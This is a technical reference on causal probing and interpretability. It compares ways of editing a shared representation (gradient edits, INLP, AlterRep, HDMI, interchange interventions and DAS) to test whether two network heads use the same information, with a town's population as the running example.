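*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) gives an example of a demanding control. The experiment edited the part of a model's representation that indicates which task it is doing, so that it indicated a chosen mixture of tasks. In one setting, this reduced the gap between the model's output and the predicted output from 0.23 to 0.06, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The control edits stayed within the same plane of the representation but mixed up which direction stood for which task, and they left a gap of 0.14 to 0.20. Because the model does use the part of the representation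 that these edits changed, their failure to match the main edit is far more informative than the failure of an edit to something irrelevant.

### What the swap leaves alone

The swap changes only the number head's input. The span head still reads the original H, so its output doesn't change, and the experiment alone can't show that both heads depend on the swapped vectors.

In this model's architecture, the span head scores each token from that token's vector alone, so swapping the two digits' vectors in H itself would have swapped their scores. Both heads therefore depend on the vector at the marked position, at least in the cases where the number head's answer changed.

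Because the swap replaces whole vectors, it doesn't show that the two heads use the same information. The span head detects whether a digit is relevant to the answer. If the number head uses that information too, it presumably does so through the keys, which the swap leaves unchanged. The swap moves the values, which have to contain the digit itself. The prediction of 122,024 even assumes that the number head still attends to Cahul's figure as before.

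To test whether the heads share information about relevance, one would make the opposite edit, leaving the values alone and changing the keys for Cahul's figure so that the span head, given the same vectors, would rate it as irrelevant. If the number head uses the same signal, Cahul's figure should drop out of the sum, leaving 43,261.

### Two claims in opposite directions

Geva and colleagues call their main finding a "steering effect". Training with the number head changes the encoder's weights in a way that steers the span head towards marking the numbers in a calculation.

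Their conclusion from the swap is about influence in the opposite direction, from the extracted spans to the number head's answer, and about the finished model, so evidence for one of these claims isn't evidence for the other.

The paper reports the swap only for the original model. Repeating it on the versions with looser sharing would have helped show how the steering relates to the number head's dependence on the marked digits. If the swap changed answers just as often in those versions, looser sharing would have weakened the steering but not the dependence.

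### Two more settings, without an edit

The paper also tests two other pairs of heads, but only for the steering effect. The first pair uses HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. One head marks a span of text as the answer, and the other classifies the answer as yes, no, a span, or missing. The researchers looked at what the span head marks when the answer is yes or no. For example, the model correctly answers no when asked whether the bands Goo Goo Dolls and Echosmith formed in the same city, and the span head's top five spans include "New York" and "Chino, California".

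With joint training, the span head's top five spans on 60.5% of the yes/no questions covered every sentence that human annotators had marked as supporting the answer. The figure was 53.9% for a span head trained alone. Unlike on DROP, most of this coverage was present without joint training. Adding a layer to each head lowered the joint figure to 56.8%.

The second pair has a head that answers HotpotQA questions and a head that summarises news articles by choosing three sentences. Given a HotpotQA question and its context, the jointly trained summarisation head chose sentences that covered 79% of the supporting facts. A summarisation head trained only on news covered 69%, the first three sentences 60%, and three random sentences 53%. The jointly trained head was slightly worse at summarising news, so it hadn't become a better summariser in general.

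When the researchers masked the question, the summarisation head's coverage fell from 79% to 66%, which shows that the head's choices depend on the question. But they changed only the input and didn't edit H directly, so the test doesn't show whether the question-answering heads use the same part of H.

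## How can a shared representation be edited to agree with one head?

Geva and colleagues used the span head to decide where to edit H, and took the new content from another position in the passage. The head that guides the edit can also determine the new content. An experimenter chooses an output for that head, changes H until the head produces it, and then runs the measured head on the edited H.

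Many edits would usually produce the chosen output, and they can have very different effects on the measured head. The methods below differ mainly in which of these edits they make. Researchers developed most of these methods for probes, but the same formulas apply to heads trained with the network. Here, h is the vector to edit, usually the one at a single position in H, and A(h) is the guiding head's output.

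### Following the gradient

In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) tested a version of BERT on ambiguous sentences with a missing word, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". "Were" fits if she saw both falling, and "was" fits if only the dog fell. A probe estimated the sentence's grammatical structure from the model's internal vectors. The researchers wanted to make the probe output one structure or the other and see which verb the model then gave a higher probability.

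They started from the original h and repeatedly took a step of the form

h ← h − η ∇L(A(h), t),

where t is the output they wanted from the probe, L measures how far the probe's actual output is from t, and η sets the size of the step. The gradient ∇L lists how quickly L rises with each number in h, so stepping against it lowers L. Training a network uses the same kind of step to change its weights. Here the weights of the probe and the model stay fixed, and only h changes. The researchers stopped once L had failed to improve for 5,000 steps in a row, and let the model's remaining layers compute a prediction from the result.

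This procedure does not explicitly protect the rest of h. How much of it stays the same depends on the head and the kind of step. If the head is linear, A(h) = a·h, and L is half the squared error, then the gradient is (a·h − t)a. Every gradient step is therefore along a, and the component of h perpendicular to a does not change.

Tucker and colleagues used the Adam optimizer, which rescales the step separately for each number in h. Its first step moves every number with a nonzero gradient by nearly the same amount, even those that barely affect the head's output. Some of their probes were nonlinear, so their gradients change direction as h moves, and the final edit depends on the path taken.

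### Limiting the size of the edit

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, put a limit ε on how far each number in h can move. They borrowed three methods from work on adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an input to fool a classifier. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

h′ = h − ε sgn(∇L(A(h), t)).

The function sgn keeps only the sign of each number in the gradient, so every number in h with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε. (If the property has only two values, stepping away from the current value gives the same edit as stepping towards the other one.)

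Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α. After each step it pulls back any number that has moved further than ε from where it started:

hₖ₊₁ = clip(hₖ − α sgn(∇L(A(hₖ), t)), h − ε, h + ε).

Canby and colleagues used 40 steps and tried values of ε from 0.005 to 5. Their third method, AutoAttack, combines several attacks under the same limit.

All three methods change each number by at most ε, but the whole edit can still be large. In a BERT vector with 768 numbers, an FGSM edit with ε = 0.112 has a length of 0.112 × √768 ≈ 3.1.

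FGSM edits can also change parts of h that the guiding head barely uses. If the guiding head is linear with weights a = (1, 0.01), FGSM moves both numbers in h equally far, so the output of a measured head that uses only the second number can change almost as much as the guiding head's output. A plain gradient edit that changed A by the same amount would move the second number only about 1% as far as the first. An experimenter who used FGSM might well conclude that the heads share information when most of the effect comes from the sign function.

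### Removing a property by repeated projection

Instead of moving a head's output to a new value, an edit can remove the information behind it. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed iterative nullspace projection (INLP) for this. They train a linear classifier with weights w to predict the property, and then subtract the part of h that lies along w:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w.

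After this edit, w·h′ = 0 for every input, so the classifier gives every input the same output. The edit leaves the component of h perpendicular to w unchanged, and it moves h the shortest distance needed to make w·h′ = 0.

A new classifier can often still recover the property from what remains, because several directions carry information about it. INLP trains another classifier on the projected vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats until no linear classifier does better than guessing the most common answer. Each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so the final edit keeps the part of each vector that is perpendicular to all of them.

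This guarantee covers only linear classifiers. In a test on word vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues removed information about whether words are associated with men or women. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%.

*Shielded Representations* (2023) shows that projection can also be written as a gradient step. Let f(h) be the classifier's score, and take ½f(h)² as the loss, which is zero when the classifier is undecided. Its gradient is f∇f. A step of size 1/‖∇f‖² gives

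h′ = h − f(h)∇f / ‖∇f‖².

For a linear score f(h) = w·h, this is exactly the projection above. For a nonlinear classifier, the direction varies from input to input.

The number of projection rounds matters in a test between two heads. Projecting out the guiding head's own weights is enough to make its output constant, and any further rounds remove directions that the head never used. If the measured head responds only to those further rounds, it uses information about the property, but not the information that the guiding head uses. The BERT experiments described at the start of this reference used INLP, and the edit that removed 738 of 768 directions must have taken out far more than any one linear probe used.

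### Moving to the other side of the boundary

INLP leaves h exactly on each classifier's boundary, where it may not resemble any vector the model normally computes. For example, a blank in a sentence is either inside a relative clause or outside it, but the edited vector encodes neither. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) proposed AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers but moves h to a chosen side of each boundary. AlterRep changes a property's value instead of removing the property, to test how a model uses it as well as whether it does.

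One test sentence is "The skater the officers love ___ happy". The blank is outside the relative clause "the officers love", so the verb should agree with "skater". If the model's representation wrongly placed the blank inside the clause, and the model used this information as English grammar requires, it should favour "are", which agrees with "officers".

Let w₁, …, wₘ be the directions that INLP finds, each scaled to length 1, and let h_N be what is left of h after removing them all. The rule can be written as

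h⁺ = h_N + α(|w₁·h| w₁ + … + |wₘ·h| wₘ)
h⁻ = h_N − α(|w₁·h| w₁ + … + |wₘ·h| wₘ).

Every classifier classifies h⁺ as inside a relative clause and h⁻ as outside one, unless h was exactly on that classifier's boundary. The researchers used eight directions and α = 4. If w₁·h was −0.5, it becomes 2 in h⁺. If it was +0.5, it also becomes 2, so AlterRep changes even vectors that were already on the right side. If h was very close to the boundary, with w₁·h = −0.01, the value only reaches 0.04. The edited vector's distance from the boundary therefore depends on where h started, whereas gradient descent moves h toward a chosen output.

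AlterRep holds h_N fixed, but the eight directions may carry information besides clause boundaries. The greatest risk in this experiment was that they also carried information about singular and plural, because changing that could directly change the choice between "is" and "are". Ravfogel and colleagues reduced this risk by training the classifiers only on past-tense sentences, where most English verbs have the same form in the singular and the plural. For any pair of heads, it makes sense to find the edit using examples that vary as little as possible in whatever the measured head predicts.

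### Using the model's own output as the guide

Hidden-state Driven Margin Intervention (HDMI) needs no probe to make the edit. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, use the language model's own output head instead. Take "The key ___ on the table", where the model prefers "is", and suppose the researcher wants it to prefer "are". The margin is the difference between the scores of the two words:

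M(h) = score of "are" − score of "is".

HDMI raises the margin by repeatedly stepping along its gradient:

h ← h + α∇M(h).

At the model's final layer, each word's score is linear in h. Writing w_are and w_is for the two words' weights, the gradient is always w_are − w_is, so K steps give

h′ = h + Kα(w_are − w_is).

Khorasani and colleagues took 30 steps with α = 1. The method edits only one layer at one position and doesn't change the weights. It doesn't stop once "are" scores higher than "is", so the edit may be much larger than necessary.

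They also prove that, at the final layer, no other edit of the same length raises the margin more. An edit chosen only to raise the score of "are" can lower the margin. For example, if w_is equaled 2w_are, any edit that raised the score of "are" would raise the score of "is" twice as much.

HDMI avoids the risk that a probe picks up something the model ignores. But an edit designed to make the model output "are" will do so whether or not the model was using grammatical number, so the change of verb isn't evidence that it was. A researcher has to measure another head to find out. Khorasani and colleagues use a separately trained probe to check whether the edited vector now encodes a plural subject. In their setup, the model's output is the guiding head and the probe is the measured head, the reverse of Tucker and colleagues' experiment.

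### Two edits with the same effect on one head

To see why the choice of edit matters, suppose both heads are linear, with A = a·h and B = b·h. Any edit δ with a·δ = d changes A by d.

The smallest such edit is along a. Any part of δ perpendicular to a would make the edit longer without changing A. This gives

δ = d a / (a·a), so B changes by d (a·b) / (a·a).

For a linear head, plain gradient descent converges to this solution. The projection in INLP is the special case in which d brings A to zero.

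Another option is to change h the way it normally changes when A does. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of h, which records how much each pair of its numbers varies together across ordinary inputs. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, show that the direction to use is Σa / (aᵀΣa). It is what you get by taking each number in h and fitting a least-squares line that predicts it from A. The edit is

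δ = d Σa / (aᵀΣa), so B changes by d (bᵀΣa) / (aᵀΣa) = d Cov(A, B) / Var(A).

The last fraction is the slope of the line you get by plotting B against A for ordinary inputs. The edit therefore reproduces the correlation between the two outputs, and you could calculate its result from a list of those outputs without editing anything.

In the simplest case where the two edits disagree, h consists of two numbers, u and v. The guiding head reads only u, so a = (1, 0), and the measured head reads only v, so b = (0, 1). Both numbers have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. We want to lower A by 2, so d = −2.

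- The smallest edit is (−2, 0), and B changes by 0.
- The edit along normal variation is (−2, −1.6), and B changes by −1.6.

If h starts at (1, 1), the first edit gives (−1, 1) and the second gives (−1, −0.6). Suppose the measured head outputs yes when B is positive and no when B is negative. Its output stays the same under the first edit and flips under the second, although both edits have the same effect on the guiding head.

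More generally, the edit (−2, t) lowers A by 2 and changes B by t, for any t. The same freedom exists for any two linear heads unless a and b are parallel. So an edit that makes the guiding head give the desired output can change the measured head's output by any amount.

### Which edit gives the right answer?

In the example, the heads read different numbers, so the smallest edit correctly shows no shared use. The other edit changes B only because it also changes v directly. Changing both numbers can't show whether the heads use the same one, as with the two stored copies of Cahul's population.

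Still, researchers often prefer edits that follow normal variation, with good reason. Haufe and colleagues describe two sensors, one that picks up a brain signal plus interference from the heartbeat and one that picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal, so the ideal weights are (1, −1). The smallest edit that raises the recovered signal by 2 adds 1 to the first reading and subtracts 1 from the second, which looks like a stronger signal combined with a weaker heartbeat. If the signal and the heartbeat are unrelated, the edit along normal variation adds 2 to the first reading and leaves the second alone, as a real increase in the signal would.

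The smallest edit also depends on how the network stores its information. Suppose a second encoder outputs u and u + v instead of u and v, and the measured head subtracts the first number from the second to recover v. Both networks give the same outputs for every input, but in the second network b = (−1, 1), and the smallest edit that lowers A by 2 raises B by 2. The edit along normal variation lowers B by 1.6 in both networks.

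I don't think this counts against the smallest edit. In the second network, the measured head does use the number that the guiding head reads, although only to subtract it. Shared use depends on how a network works inside, so two networks with identical outputs can differ in it. An edit that always gives two such networks the same result therefore can't test for shared use.

In practice, a·b is almost never exactly zero. Two random directions in a 768-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about ±0.04, so a small effect on B should be compared with the effects of random edits before anyone draws conclusions from it.

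### How different are the two edits in practice?

In real language models, a probe's weights can differ greatly from the corresponding direction of normal variation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained 150 linear probes on two models and compared the two directions for each probe. The median cosine was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular directions.

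If an edit along normal variation changes the probe's output as much as the smallest possible edit does, it is longer by a factor of one over this cosine. At the median values, that factor would be about 3.3 or 4.3, and over 90% of the longer edit's squared length would lie in directions that don't affect the probe's output. If the measured head changes, those directions may well be the cause.

A practical weakness of the smallest edit is that it depends on the probe's exact weights, which vary with the training questions. When the researchers trained each probe five times on different subsets of the questions, the two least similar weight vectors had a median cosine of 0.82 to 0.84. The corresponding median for the direction of normal variation was 0.99.

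A popular way to steer language models is to add the difference between the average representation of texts that have some property and the average for texts that don't. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, explain how this relates to probing. Write Δμ for the difference between the averages and Σ_W for the covariance within each group of texts. They compare directions of the form

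(Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where I is the identity matrix. A large λ gives almost exactly Δμ. A smaller λ corrects more strongly for variation within the groups, which helps to tell them apart. For the linear classifier that separates the groups best, multiplying its weights by the overall covariance gives back the direction Δμ. Steering with the difference between averages is therefore an edit along normal variation.

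Sadeghi and Becker found that the directions that worked best for steering were closer to Δμ than the best probe was, even when they compared edits with equal side effects on unrelated text. This result is useful for controlling a model but harder to interpret as evidence about what the model uses, because an edit along Δμ also changes other features that tend to occur with the property.

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, constructed both kinds of edit for language models that choose actions in a grid world or an online shop. A probe reads how good each available action is. In the grid world, one edit is the smallest change that gives the probe's four outputs their new values. The other comes from a regression of changes in the hidden state, Δh, on changes in the value of the actions, Δv. Leaving out the weights on individual examples and a penalty on large coefficients,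 it finds the matrix C that minimizes

Σᵢ ‖Δhᵢ − CΔvᵢ‖².

The regression-based edit influenced the models' choices more consistently. In the grid world, Luo and colleagues fitted it to pairs of situations that differ only in whether one cell is blocked. This excludes many of the accidental correlations that come from comparing unrelated maps. But blocking a cell changes every part of h that depends on that cell, so if the model stores the value of an action in two places, the edit will still change both.

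### Exchanging the heads

Suppose we now swap the roles, and edit h to change B by d while measuring A. The two formulas become

smallest edit: A changes by d (a·b) / (b·b)
normal variation: A changes by d Cov(A, B) / Var(B).

Only the denominators differ from before, and they are always positive, so if lowering A lowers B, then lowering B with the same kind of edit lowers A. If one effect is zero, so is the other. In the example with u and v, lowering B by 2 changes A by 0 under the smallest edit and by −1.6 under the other, the same as before.

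The sizes of the two effects can differ, but this doesn't reveal a direction of influence either. If A gives the population of Cahul in thousands and B gives it in single inhabitants, lowering A by 1 lowers B by 1,000, while lowering B by 1 lowers A by 0.001. This difference comes entirely from the units. The two effects are equal for the smallest edit if a and b have the same length, and for edits along normal variation if A and B have the same variance.

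For linear heads on the same layer, the result has the same sign whether a probe guides the edit and the model's output is measured, as is usual, or the output guides the edit and the probe is measured. Khorasani and colleagues use the second arrangement, which can be more convenient, but neither arrangement can show that the head guiding the edit influences the head being measured.

### When the heads are not linear

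All of this holds only if both heads are linear functions of the edited layer. This is often a good approximation at the final layer of a language model, since each word's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h. If the probe on that layer is also linear, the effect of the smallest edit on the margin between two words can be computed from the weights alone with a single dot product, so running the edited model adds no information.

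If further nonlinear computation comes between the edited layer and the measured output, the result is no longer so easy to predict, and the test can be informative. Suppose half of the questions about Cahul and Soroca ask for their combined population, and the other half ask how many more people live in Cahul. The guiding head reads h₁, which encodes the population of Soroca, and another number, c, is +1 for sums and −1 for differences. Soroca's contribution to the answer is

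B = c h₁,

which isn't linear in h, because it multiplies two of its numbers.

If c is unrelated to h₁, then A and B are uncorrelated across the questions, and the regression slope is zero. But lowering h₁ by 2 lowers B by 2 when the question asks for a sum and raises B by 2 when it asks for a difference. The edit shows a dependence that the correlation does not, and we can predict the direction of the effect for each question. In this example both kinds of edit change only h₁, so they give the same result.

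The problem of two copies remains when the heads are nonlinear. If the measured head computes something complicated from v alone, an edit along normal variation will still change v and so may change the answer. We also still can't infer a direction of influence by swapping the roles of the two heads. For a given input, any smooth head is nearly linear over a small enough range, so very small gradient edits have effects of the same sign in both directions. Larger edits can break this symmetry, but that wouldn't show that one head influences the other, because parallel heads don't receive each other's outputs.

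The linear result doesn't apply to Geva and colleagues' swap, because their model's number head is a decoder with many nonlinear layers. It also doesn't apply to most edits in the earlier layers of a language model, where a probe's weights can leave out important information. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) finds that probes rely partly on directions with little effect on the model's later computation. Restricting probes to the directions with the largest effects made them much better for steering, while their median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. A researcher could not have identified those directions from the probes' weights, because the size of a direction's effect depends on what the later layers do with h.

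## What does swapping in a value from another input add?

An edit computed from a head's weights can produce a vector that the encoder would never compute from real text. In an interchange intervention, the experimenter instead runs the network on two inputs, the base and the source, copies part of the internal representation from the source run into the base run, and lets the network finish the base run. Geva and colleagues' swap moved vectors between positions in one passage, but an interchange intervention copies between inputs at the same position, so the copied part takes a value that it also has on a real input.

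Because the copied part comes from a known input, researchers can also use a hypothesis about what it encodes to predict exactly what the new output should be.

### A network that adds three numbers

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three single-digit numbers, x, y and z. Suppose it first computes x + y at some internal place L, and then adds z. The test of this hypothesis has four steps:

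1. Run the base, (1, 2, 3). The output is 6.
2. Run the source, (4, 5, 6), and save the value at L.
3. Run the base again, putting the saved value at L.
4. Compare the output with the prediction, 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

An output of 12 fits the hypothesis, but it would also fit some others. Each number in this source is 3 higher than in the base, so copying the sum of any two of them gives 12. The source (2, 5, 9) separates these possibilities:

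| What L encodes | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (2, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 10 |
| x + z | 12 | 13 |
| y + z | 12 | 15 |
| x alone | 9 | 7 |
| nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

The 1,000 possible inputs give a million pairs of base and source. If the prediction holds for all these pairs, every change to x + y in the hypothesis has an equivalent change at L.

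### When does a network implement an algorithm?

Causal abstraction is the general theory behind this test. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as the corresponding change inside the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, express the condition as an equation, which in slightly different notation is

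τ(Run(Netᵢ)) = Run(Alg_ω(i)).

Here i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's internal state into values of the algorithm's variables. Running the edited network and then translating the result must give the same values as running the edited algorithm.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation doesn't specify where the network represents each variable. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, divides the neurons into separate groups, one for each variable and one for neurons that match no variable. The neurons in each variable's group must determine its value.

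A group of neurons can encode something that none of them encodes alone. Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are each 0 or 1. Two hidden neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). The variable "x₁ equals x₂" is true exactly when the two neurons have the same value. If the first neuron is 0, the inputs may be equal or x₂ may be larger.

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that produce the same output in the network as in the algorithm. A score of 100% for every variable means that [all the swaps have the same effect in both](#), which is how *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) defines a perfect match.

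Swapping a part of the network that does nothing can still earn a middling score. If a variable is true half the time, a random base and source agree on it half the time. The algorithm predicts no change for those pairs, so the swap gets them all right. In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) therefore score the pairs that should change the variable separately from the pairs that shouldn't.

### Swapping a direction instead of a neuron

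A network can follow an algorithm exactly and still fail the test if the experimenter swaps single neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its two neurons are

h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°
h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°,

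and it outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8.

If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), copying the first input's value from the source should make the output true. But copying h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the output stays false, because the network rotates its inputs by 20° and so neither neuron holds one input alone. If the experimenter rotates the vector back, swaps its first coordinate, and rotates it forward again, the sum becomes 1.88 and the output is true.

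Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns such a rotation. Write h_b and h_s for the base and source vectors. For a single direction w of length 1, the swap is

h′ = h_b + (w·h_s − w·h_b) w.

The edited vector has the source's value along w and the base's values in all perpendicular directions. With several directions, DAS swaps a whole subspace. It starts from some rotation, makes many swaps, measures how far the outputs are from the algorithm's predictions, and improves the rotation by gradient descent. The network's weights don't change. (Training the network itself to pass such tests is a different technique.)

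The algorithm doesn't have to account for everything in h. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS with an extra subspace for activity that doesn't affect the behaviour. The experimenter has to choose a layer and the size of each subspace, although Boundless DAS, a variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the size too.

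Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried DAS on a network that takes two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs have the same relation (both equal or both unequal). They hypothesized that the network computes whether each pair is equal and then compares the two results. In the first layer, DAS reached 100% accuracy. The best groups of whole neurons found by a systematic search reached 60%, and the groups closest to the learned rotation reached 73%. Guessing gives 50%. These results are the best of three runs and were scored on the same data that trained the rotation, so they somewhat favor DAS, but the gap is large.

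### One variable or two?

For two heads, the natural approach is to write one algorithm in which they share a variable and another in which they don't, then look for swaps for which the algorithms give different outputs.

Suppose an encoder processes a passage about the town of Cahul. A size head outputs whether the town has more than 25,000 inhabitants, and a number head outputs the population. In the shared algorithm, a single variable S, the population, determines both outputs. In the separate algorithm, S1 determines the size head's output and S2 determines the number head's. The encoder computes S1 and S2 from the text, so they are equal for every passage.

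The base passage gives the population as 28,763, so the outputs are "yes" and 28,763. The source is the same passage with 18,763, which gives "no" and 18,763. Copying S from the source should give the source's outputs, and so should copying S1 and S2 together, so these swaps can't distinguish the algorithms. Copying only S1 should give "no" and 28,763, and copying only S2 should give "yes" and 18,763. The shared algorithm can't produce either of these contradictory pairs.

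To see what a search through a real representation might find, suppose the encoder stores the population, in thousands, as two numbers, u and v, that are always equal. The table gives the outputs for three possible pairs of heads. "Diagonal" means the direction (1, 1)/√2.

| Direction swapped | Size head reads u, number head reads v | Both heads read u | Both heads read the average of u and v |
|---|---|---|---|
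| u | no; 28,763 | no; 18,763 | no; 23,763 |
| v | yes; 18,763 | yes; 28,763 | no; 23,763 |
| Diagonal | no; 18,763 | no; 18,763 | no; 18,763 |

Swapping the diagonal replaces both numbers at once, because u and v always rise and fall together. So a single direction passes every test of the shared algorithm even in the first network, where the heads read different numbers. A perfect score for S therefore doesn't show that both heads use the same number.

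DAS also doesn't remove the problem that many edits have the same effect on the guiding head. If the search uses only the size head, u and the diagonal both get a perfect score in the first network, but only the diagonal changes the number head's answer.

The experimenter can fix this by including both heads in the search and giving them opposite targets, so that the size head takes the source's answer and the number head keeps the base's. In the first network, this rules out the diagonal and leaves u. The experimenter then repeats the search with the targets exchanged. If both searches find subspaces that work on new passages, the heads can be changed independently, as the separate algorithm predicts. In the other two networks, neither search can succeed because both heads depend on the same number.

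A failed search is weaker evidence, since the experimenter may have picked the wrong layer or too small a subspace. The failure is much more informative if the same kind of search, in the same layer, finds a subspace that changes both heads. Shared use by the two heads is then a good explanation for why the search couldn't separate them.

A stricter test copies S1 and S2 from different passages. If S1 comes from a passage with 18,763 and S2 from one with 38,763, the heads should output "no" and 38,763. The encoder never produces this combination of u and v by itself, so the result also depends on how the heads handle activations outside the normal range.

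Geiger, Wu and colleagues studied a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence follows from another, where the sentences differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace that seemed to encode whether the first word implies the second, with a perfect score. But a second rotation within this subspace split it into one part for each word's identity, with an accuracy of up to 98%, so the network had stored the two words there rather than the relation between them. Trying the same split on the equality network gave an accuracy of 51%, about chance, so that network does seem to encode equality itself.

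### Finding where to swap

Running DAS separately for every layer and subspace size is slow. PLOT first records how a swap changes the output for each variable in the algorithm and each candidate place in the network. It then uses optimal transport to match variables to places, minimizing the total squared distance between their effects. DAS only has to search the places with good matches.

In one experiment by Chang and colleagues, a small network adds two four-bit binary numbers and has a separate linear readout for each of the five bits of the answer. The algorithm adds column by column and carries a 1 where needed. For example, 7 + 1 is 0111 + 0001, which equals 1000. Copying "no carry" into the lowest column should change the answer to 0110, or 6, so three output bits should change together.

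Averaged over the three internal carries, DAS scored 99.1% both with and without PLOT's guidance, but the guidance cut the time from 55 seconds to 15. On multiple-choice questions with the language model Gemma-2-2B, guided DAS scored 87.5% in 25 minutes, while full DAS scored 89.6% in 510 minutes.

The addition experiment comes close to testing S with several heads, because a single carry affects several readouts. It doesn't test the rival algorithm, in which the network keeps separate copies of the carry for different bits. PLOT could help test for separate copies if the effects on each head were recorded separately. A location that encodes only S1 would then match an effect that changes the size head but not the number head.

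Testing two heads may not require writing down a full algorithm. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) specifies only the possible answers and a rule for which answer should follow a swap, and takes the target from the model's own output. For two heads, the rule could be that the size head takes the source's answer and the number head keeps its own.

Swapping also handles wrong answers better. In a test on science questions, Muratore and Mathis swapped the values in a subspace between questions and checked whether the model then gave the answer it had given to the source question. When that answer was wrong, the model repeated it on 85.9% of pairs if the subspace had been trained on the model's own answers, and on 72.1% if it had been trained on the correct answers. Someone testing what a head uses should therefore train the subspace on the head's own outputs,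 including its mistakes. Muratore and Mathis warn that more than one subspace may support the same swaps, as the diagonal does in the Cahul example.

### How many swaps are enough?

Interchange intervention accuracy is an estimate from a sample of swaps. If the experimenter fixes the number of swaps n in advance, a standard bound puts the true accuracy within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the estimate with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 swaps and 95% confidence, that is 4.3 percentage points either way. But experimenters often look at the results along the way and stop when they seem good enough, and then the guarantee no longer holds.

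Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses intervals that stay valid however often the experimenter looks. One version works like a series of bets. To test whether the true accuracy could be m, start with a capital of 1 and, after each swap, multiply it by

1 + λ(B − m),

where B is 1 if the swap matched the prediction and 0 if it didn't, and λ is a stake chosen before seeing the result. If m is the true accuracy, no way of choosing the stakes makes money on average, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The experimenter can therefore rule out any m for which it does.

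The betting method can need far fewer runs. Asiaee compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a version that keeps half the neurons in one layer. Showing that the two networks agree on at least 90% of swaps took 64 runs with the betting method and 1,141 with a simpler method that also allows repeated checks of the results.

The result holds only for the kind of swap tested. The two networks agreed 99% of the time when each of the remaining neurons had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. A report on two heads should therefore explain how the experimenter chose the sources and the subspaces.

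Asiaee states that the method certifies the estimate, not the explanation. In the Cahul example, swapping the diagonal has a true accuracy of 100% for S, and a certificate for that accuracy would be correct even in the network where the heads share nothing.

### Can any network be matched to any algorithm?

DAS uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows other ways of translating between h and the algorithm's variables. An alignment map φ is any reversible function that turns h into a new list of numbers. The experimenter replaces some of these numbers with those from another input and converts the result back with φ⁻¹. A rotation may miss something that a network encodes nonlinearly, which is a good reason to allow more complex maps.

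Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any restriction on φ, every network can be matched perfectly to every algorithm for its task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different vectors in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
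- In every layer, each possible output results from at least one vector.
- The network has enough neurons in the right order to assign some to each step of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because each vector identifies its input, so φ can act as an enormous lookup table. It can be chosen so that, for any base and source, the swap produces a vector that gives the algorithm's answer, even if the network computes nothing like the algorithm's variables.

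Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as alignment maps. On the equality task, accuracy with linear maps fell sharply in the third layer, as Geiger, Wu and colleagues had found. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer seemed to show where the network represents equality. The most complex map reached over 80% accuracy even on a network with random weights, which can't do the task.

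They also tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's only variable records the order of the names. Models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learned the task, but nonlinear maps could still align them with the algorithm. On untrained models of every size, the maps reached 100% accuracy. These models violate the fifth assumption, so the problem also occurs in practice where the theorem doesn't apply.

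For an algorithm that copies the first object and does everything else in one step, accuracy stayed near 50% even with nonlinear maps, probably because the maps weren't complex enough. The learned map also failed on test sentences when their names differed from those in the training sentences.

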